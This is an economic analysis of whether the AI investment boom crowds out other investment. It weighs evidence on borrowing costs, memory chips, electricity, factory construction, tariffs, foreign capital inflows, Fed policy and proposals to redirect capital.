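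Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimate that AI debt has raised corporate borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). That is a small effect, about 0.3% of non-AI business investment. Axios' summary doesn't make clear whether they measured only the effect on spreads, which would miss Yardeni's channel. AI has probably raised long-term rates somewhat, but the case for calling it the main cause is weak because deficits and oil prices are also pushing rates up.

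### Memory chips, power and builders

The competition for physical inputs is easier to see. AI servers need large amounts of fast memory, which comes from the same few manufacturers that make memory for phones, computers and cars. Those manufacturers can switch production lines to AI memory quickly, but building a new factory takes years, so less ordinary memory is available. In December 2025 Kedrosky told Krugman that the shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, not in memory for PCs. By May 2026 memory chip prices had risen substantially, and Liberty Street Economics reported that AI-driven demand was raising the prices of consumer electronics. By October Krugman was saying that soaring chip prices were hurting carmakers and PC makers.

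Electricity is scarce for similar reasons. Kedrosky told Krugman that a new gas plant takes four to five years, and that Amazon had complained to Oregon's regulator that it couldn't get the power promised for three data centers. Dutta noted that utility bills were already rising substantially in parts of the Midwest and Southeast, leaving households with less to spend on other things.

Builders are also moving to data centers, where Rindels and Mericle find that gross margins are more than twice those on non-tech projects. This draws labor and equipment away from other sites. They also find that AI displaces other technology spending, both at the hyperscalers and at companies that cut their software budgets to pay for AI services. This supports Kedrosky's August 2025 remark that the reallocation extended to "internal budgets", but the shift has little effect on GDP because one kind of technology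 spending replaces another.

### Tech investment against everything else

Krugman's main evidence in October 2026 was a chart of changes in investment as a share of GDP since the start of 2023. Business investment in information processing equipment and software rose while all other investment fell, which he calls "dramatic crowding out". A second chart, from the financier Steve Rattner, shows a similar pattern in construction, with data centers rising while housing, offices and factories decline.

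The charts show that other investment has weakened, but not why. Mortgage rates were already high in 2023, after the Fed raised interest rates to fight inflation, and many offices had emptied during the pandemic. Both would have held back construction even if no data centers had been built. Much of the period also came before the AI companies started borrowing heavily.

Investment outside AI recovered in the first half of 2026, even as AI borrowing surged. This is rough evidence that the borrowing was not seriously damaging other investment through interest rates. Bushmeneva finds that, excluding information processing equipment, spending was rising in 30% of investment categories at the end of 2025 and in 50% by the second quarter of 2026. Investment in industrial equipment was 7.4% higher than a year earlier.

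This suggests that any capital AI took from other sectors was not enough to stop them growing. It doesn't rule out crowding out, because tax breaks and defense orders were also pushing investment up, and 50% is still below the long-run average. Some of the recovery also came from AI, as spending on electrical equipment jumped to supply data centers.

### The 1990s precedent

Kedrosky told Krugman that something similar had happened in the 1990s, when the telecom boom left American manufacturers short of capital just as competition from China was growing. But when Krugman later ran his comparison for that decade, he found that tech investment and all other investment had both risen.

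Krugman thinks other investment is suffering now, when it did not in the 1990s, because inflows of foreign money have not surged as they did then. A country's investment has to equal its own saving plus the net amount it receives from abroad. If tech investment rises by 1% of GDP and saving stays the same, either other investment falls by 1% of GDP or foreigners supply the difference. They supplied a great deal in the 1990s, but Krugman sees no sign of a similar surge in recent balance of payments data.

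*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), gives reason to expect an inflow of foreign capital. About 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad, and a country that buys more from abroad than it sells must borrow or sell assets to cover the difference. Using data from 1993 to 2019, the economists estimate that a typical burst of progress in capital equipment raised investment by about 2% within a year and widened the current account deficit by 0.2% of GDP. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so a 2% rise is roughly 0.3% of GDP. By this rough calculation, foreigners financed about two-thirds of the extra investment.

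The note and Krugman's observation are compatible, because the note estimates the effect of past booms, not the inflow today. If the old pattern held, the 1.2-point rise in computing investment that Klein measured would have brought in extra foreign capital worth about 0.8% of GDP. Tariffs or weaker demand may have cut other imports enough to offset this, leaving the total deficit little changed. In that case, Americans are making room for AI by buying less of something else, as Krugman argues. Yardeni observes that private foreign investors have bought more corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year, but this shows which American assets they prefer, not whether the total inflow has grown.

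The 1990s data count against Kedrosky's claim that telecom left too little capital for everyone else. Manufacturing could still have been short of capital, since "all other investment" covers far more than manufacturing. The foreign money may also have hurt manufacturers through the exchange rate. Foreigners need dollars to buy American assets, and that demand strengthens the dollar and makes American exports more expensive. This form of Dutch disease can hurt even a factory that can borrow easily.

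### Can AI both prop up growth and crowd out other sectors?

The more AI investment crowds out other activity, the less economic growth depends on it, which weakens the claim that AI is masking a weak economy. Suppose the economy grows by 2% and AI contributes one percentage point. The usual accounting implies that growth would have been 1% without AI. But if AI displaced activity worth 0.4 points, growth without it would have been 1.4%, so AI added only 0.6 points. If AI displaced a full point of activity, growth would have been 2% with or without it.

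Imports further reduce what the economy would lose without AI investment, because much AI hardware comes from abroad, while American builders do most of the work on a house. If deducting imports lowers AI's contribution from 1 point to 0.5, and AI investment still displaces 0.4 points of domestic output, the economy would lose only 0.1 points without it.

How much this matters depends on which estimate is right. Goldman's $10 billion is about 0.03% of GDP, which would barely change AI's contribution. Furman's rough guess was that other sectors might have replaced half of it. Rindels and Mericle conclude that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the activity it crowds out.

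The two claims also require different economic conditions. If only AI kept the US out of recession in early 2025, as Kedrosky argues, there would have been idle workers, and AI spending would have been more likely to help other businesses than to raise their borrowing costs. Crowding out through interest rates fits late 2026 better, when inflation was higher and long-term rates had risen. The other two channels depend less on full employment, because memory chips can be scarce and venture investors can lose interest in other sectors even when unemployment is high.

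Kedrosky's two views are compatible if AI has caused some of the weakness it masks. But then growth without AI understates the economy's underlying health, because some of the missing growth would return if the boom ended, though not at once. Companies can cancel chip orders within months, while builders need time to respond to lower interest rates. In the example above, the economy could lose nearly the full point at first and regain the 0.4 only later.

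## Manufacturing, tariffs and the risk of misreading the economy

Kedrosky thinks that people who overlook capital spending on AI will draw the wrong lessons about policy. He compares them to his dog, which thinks its barking drives away a mailman who would have left anyway. In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs to their highest level in about 90 years, and the economy kept growing. Kedrosky told Krugman that spending on data centers caused the growth in the first half of that year, which people could easily credit to the tariffs instead.

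Tariffs don't explain the AI boom well, because the government exempted much of the hardware. Imports of servers, high-end chips and power systems were up 64% for the year by the fall of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted.

It is less clear that officials misunderstood what was happening. Two months before Kedrosky spoke with Krugman, Sarin (2025) argued in the New York Times piece *There Are Two Economies* that the AI boom was hiding the damage from Trump's policies. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) suspects that the administration befriended the AI industry because it believed growth depended on data centers. If so, officials had noticed AI capex but overestimated how much the economy needed it, which is a different mistake from the dog's.

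### The argument about factories

Kedrosky applies the same idea to manufacturing. His argument has five steps:

1. The government wants tariffs to bring factories back to the US.
2. A manufacturer has to raise a lot of capital before a new factory earns anything.
3. AI is absorbing that capital, so manufacturers outside semiconductors can hardly raise any.
4. Few companies build factories.
5. Officials who overlook AI conclude that tariffs should be higher.

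Kedrosky grants only for the sake of argument that tariffs would work if capital were plentiful. He does so to show that even a supporter of tariffs should care about AI capex. If capital is the obstacle, higher tariffs will fail for the same reason the first ones did.

The last step in the argument is a prediction, and the administration offered another explanation. In the report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that America's manufacturing dominance had taken decades to build and decades to lose. His explanation supports waiting rather than raising tariffs.

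### Dutch disease and Taiwan

Dutch disease gets its name from the Netherlands, where manufacturing declined after the discovery of natural gas. Gas exports hurt other exporters by pushing up the Dutch currency, and the new income raised wages and prices at home. AI has some of the same effects, since demand from data centers raises the price of electricity, memory chips and construction labor. But the Netherlands exported gas, while the US imports most of its AI hardware, so the boom can strengthen the dollar only if it attracts enough foreign investment to outweigh those imports.

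Dutch disease also works mainly through costs, whereas Kedrosky's complaint is that manufacturers can't raise money.

Kedrosky also compares the US with Taiwan, where he says the chipmaker TSMC amounts to about 15% of GDP and other manufacturers cannot borrow. American AI capex is around 2% of GDP, so each dollar would have to crowd out far more lending to leave other borrowers as short of credit. He also blamed tariffs for some of the trouble in Taiwan's other industries. The comparison works better as a warning about relying on one company, which is how he and Krugman used Denmark. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk was about 14% of Danish GDP at its peak, and then competitors produced weight-loss drugs too.

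### What has happened to factories

Factory construction has fallen a long way from a very high peak. Adjusted for inflation, it was running at more than twice its pre-pandemic pace in 2024. By the first quarter of 2026 it had dropped 21.7% but was still more than 50% above the pre-pandemic level, according to the think tank CEPR. In August companies were spending $168.2 billion a year on factory construction, 19.8% less than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. Factory Construction Falls as Clean-Tech Capacity Keeps Growing*, 2026). By October the total was at its lowest since December 2022, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*数据中心建设持续爆发 10月非住宅建筑支出增长*, 2026).

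Peck (2026) reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* that spending on data center construction reached $105 billion a year in October. Companies therefore probably still spend more on factory buildings than on data center buildings, although equipment makes up most of a data center's cost.

The trade press supports Kedrosky. Obando (2026) reports in *Data centers fueled a building boom. Now it's a fight for capital* that data center developers are borrowing so much that they limit manufacturers' access to capital. In *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026), the economist of a contractors' association says that prospects are worsening for the 88% of contractors without data center work. But contractors' backlog of heavy industrial projects, meaning contracted but unfinished work, was at a 15-month high, according to Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog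 Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026).

Equipment and lending data don't suggest a general shortage of capital either. Bushmeneva's figures show that industrial equipment investment and bank lending to businesses were both growing by mid-2026. Manufacturers need finance for machines as well as buildings, so a shortage should have held back investment in both. A shortage looked more likely in late 2025, when investment in most other equipment was falling sharply.

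### Other explanations

The end of a subsidy boom explains the fall in factory building better than AI investment does. Laws passed in 2022 subsidized chip plants and green industries, and spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, according to spiked's *America is enjoying an industrial renaissance* (2026). Experts cited in The Washington Post's *A vast divergence is opening up in America's industries of the future* attribute the later decline largely to chip projects winding down. The Bloomberg columnist Conor Sen, writing in the Taipei Times, links it to Trump's withdrawal of support for green industries. The timing fits, because the decline began about a year before the big AI companies started borrowing heavily.

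Total factory construction is also a poor test of Kedrosky's claim because chip plants are such an important part of it. He made an exception for semiconductor companies because they can raise money. If chip plants account for much of the decline in construction, much of that decline happened in the part of manufacturing that he thinks has plenty of capital.

Tariffs may also have discouraged the factory construction they were meant to encourage. If a product costs $100 to make, including $40 of imported parts, a 25% tariff on those parts adds $10 to the cost. Tariffs on competing imports may let the manufacturer charge more at home, but they don't help it sell abroad. The spiked article argues that tariffs have probably already reduced manufacturing employment because factories rely on imported inputs. If so, an official who responds to a lack of factories by raising tariffs is making a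 mistake like the one Kedrosky describes, even if AI isn't involved.

CFR's *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* argues that exempting AI hardware from tariffs gives AI an advantage over traditional manufacturing, so tariff policy may itself have pushed capital toward data centers.

The effects of interest rates are harder to separate from those of AI, because AI borrowing has probably raised rates somewhat. But factory construction kept booming until 2024, even though the Federal Reserve began raising rates in 2022. Subsidies evidently mattered more than borrowing costs during those years.

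No study yet seems to isolate AI's effect on American manufacturing. Goldman's estimate covers all non-AI investment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model investors who expect a possible jump in growth from AI, and find that this expectation raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point. If a factory lasts 40 years and its owner borrows at 7%, another half point of interest raises its first-year cost by about 5%. This could stop some marginal projects, but it is far from making capital impossible to find. A more direct test would compare manufacturers whose lenders moved heavily into AI with similar manufacturers whose lenders did not.

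### Manufacturers that gained

AI also gives some manufacturers more business. In May 2026 Sen reported that orders at GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, had grown 71% in a year, and Caterpillar's power generation sales had grown 48%. Ford was starting to make batteries for the electricity grid. In each of the previous four months, a survey measure of new factory orders had been stronger than at any time since early 2022, and manufacturing employment was growing again.

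*Data center construction boom driving historic manufacturing opportunities* (Kapadia, 2026) finds that the gains extend from multinationals such as ABB and Siemens to small family businesses. However, *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (Singhal, Kortis and Mischke, 2026) argues that AI has not yet changed investment across the wider industrial economy. A manufacturer's access to capital may now depend partly on whether it sells to data centers.

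### Interest rates and missing statistics

Krugman and Kedrosky agreed that many official statistics suit the economy of 1929, with many categories for textiles and none for AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI adoption, but Kedrosky said its question described machine learning tools that were already old ten years ago. The survey showed adoption leveling off at about 18% of large companies in the third quarter of 2025, a result he thought was ridiculous.

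Construction is an exception, because monthly figures list data centers separately. AI also isn't masking weakness in this sector, since total construction spending in September 2026 was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the US Census Bureau.

Overlooking AI could lead the Fed to misjudge interest rates, because AI investment responds little to them. Suppose AI makes up a seventh of business investment and is growing by 30% a year. If the Fed wanted total investment to stop growing, all other investment would have to fall by 5%. A central bank that watched only the total might think high rates weren't working and keep them high, while other sectors bore all the cuts.

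Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) describes a similar puzzle in 2022 and 2023, when business investment rose despite higher interest rates. AI can't explain much of that rise, since AI spending was still small and factory subsidies were pushing investment up.

Recognizing AI's role in the economy doesn't by itself justify a Fed rate cut. Sen warned in May that the economy might overheat. Computer software and accessories make up little more than 1% of the core price index that the Fed watches, but they accounted for about 18% of its average monthly increase in the first months of 2026. According to Liberty Street Economics, adopting AI can also raise companies' costs before it raises their productivity. Lower rates would help homebuilders and manufacturers but also increase demand for scarce chips and electricians.

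Weak hiring wasn't enough reason to cut rates either, because the labor force had also almost stopped growing. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Fed governor Barr (2026) puts unemployment close to its normal long-run level.

The Fed could also give AI too much credit for productivity growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour can rise because companies cut workers' hours, without any new technology. Kedrosky told Thompson that AI wasn't the reason productivity seemed to be rising. If the Fed believed it was, it might set interest rates too low, thinking the economy could grow faster without inflation.

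### If AI spending falls

Anyone who overlooks AI capex will also underestimate the risk of a sudden drop in it. Investors became more worried about such a drop in the fall of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

In late October Krugman noted that the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had risen sharply since the summer. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, looked riskiest, and Oracle was also under strain. He predicted that the buildout would run short of money because its spending had outgrown the companies' earnings and lenders were losing confidence in future profits. But construction hadn't slowed by then. Spending on data center buildings rose by at least 8% in October, for the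 fifth month in a row.

Bivens expects a crash in AI shares to do less damage than the 2008 crisis. Relative to the economy, a $10 trillion fall in stock wealth would be about half the loss households suffered then. Much of that loss was in housing, and people cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose as for each dollar of stock wealth. Bivens also thinks the AI boom's financing is less fragile.

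That last reason has weakened as companies borrow more. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a growing role for private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Columbia Business School's *Financial Risk Hiding Inside AI Boom* warns that outside investors are spreading AI risk through the financial system in ways that are only starting to show.

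The Fed might not be able to help much at first. In *Warning*, Krugman argues that it couldn't save the AI industry, just as it couldn't save technology companies after the dot-com bubble. He also doubts that it could prevent a wider recession.

Lower interest rates would encourage investment in houses and factories more than in short-lived chips, which supports Yglesias's view that the resources now going to AI would not sit idle. But those resources would take time to move, and high inflation could make the Fed slow to cut rates. Krugman would therefore welcome a shortage of finance now, because slower spending might let the bubble deflate before companies waste more money and would give the economy longer to adjust.

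### Should the government redirect capital?

Moving capital from other sectors to AI may do no harm if AI is the best use of the money. Jennifer Harris, a former Biden economic official, argued in the New York Times in June 2026 that this money was bypassing some of the country's highest priorities. Her examples include housing, manufacturing and mid-size businesses, according to *AI starving economy of resources* (Wendy, 2026), a forum post that reproduces the essay's opening. Harris also cited Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle, who thought data centers might eventually absorb nearly all the private money available for new investment outside housing.

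Harris, not Kedrosky, proposed discounted lending to housing, new businesses, energy infrastructure and critical supply chains. She also wanted an industrial policy for AI itself, using subsidies, regulation and different forms of ownership.

American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* replies that capital should go wherever it earns the highest return after allowing for risk. It argues that if AI uses up American capital, more will arrive from abroad, and that if AI disappoints, investors will move their money elsewhere. The article accepts that AI may make capital more expensive for others, but says nobody has a right to cheap capital. It also argues that government lending would reward political favorites, citing the failed solar company Solyndra.

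In his October article on crowding out, Krugman argues that the investments with the highest private returns are not necessarily the best for the country. Tax breaks, especially those in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, effectively subsidize data centers. If a data center earns 6% before tax breaks and 9% with them, while a factory earns 8% without any, investors will choose the data center even though the factory produces more value. Krugman adds that private investors also make large mistakes, such as the $80 billion Meta spent on its virtual world, the metaverse.

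Factories may also benefit people other than their owners. In *Manufacturing Matters*, Collison sets out the view that manufacturing depends heavily on network effects and economies of scale. A new factory can support suppliers and train workers that other factories then use, so losing one may hurt the rest.

These are good reasons to doubt that the market is allocating capital perfectly, but they don't show that officials would do better. Krugman's point about taxes is a stronger argument for ending the subsidy to data centers than for subsidizing their competitors. Harris expects her lending to reduce inflation by easing shortages. That could happen once the houses and power plants are finished, but building them would first increase competition for workers and materials.

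Kedrosky expects low returns on AI, which would make the reallocation wasteful. One reason he gave in December 2025 was that language models were, in his view, near a dead end and improving little outside software. Progress in 2026 contradicted that view. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in theoretical computer science, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

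Revenue also grew much faster than he expected. By March 2026, Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion in annualized revenue every week. Thompson had been very sure that AI was a bubble, but he changed his mind. He and Kedrosky still discussed whether growth would slow once most software engineers had adopted the new tools.

Kedrosky's other reasons for expecting low returns apply even if AI keeps improving. Small, cheap models could take customers from the companies spending the most. He also objects to forecasts that take the roughly $35 trillion the world spends on labor and assume AI companies will collect 10% of it. If AI could do that much work, competition would push down the price, and the companies would collect far less than $3.5 trillion.
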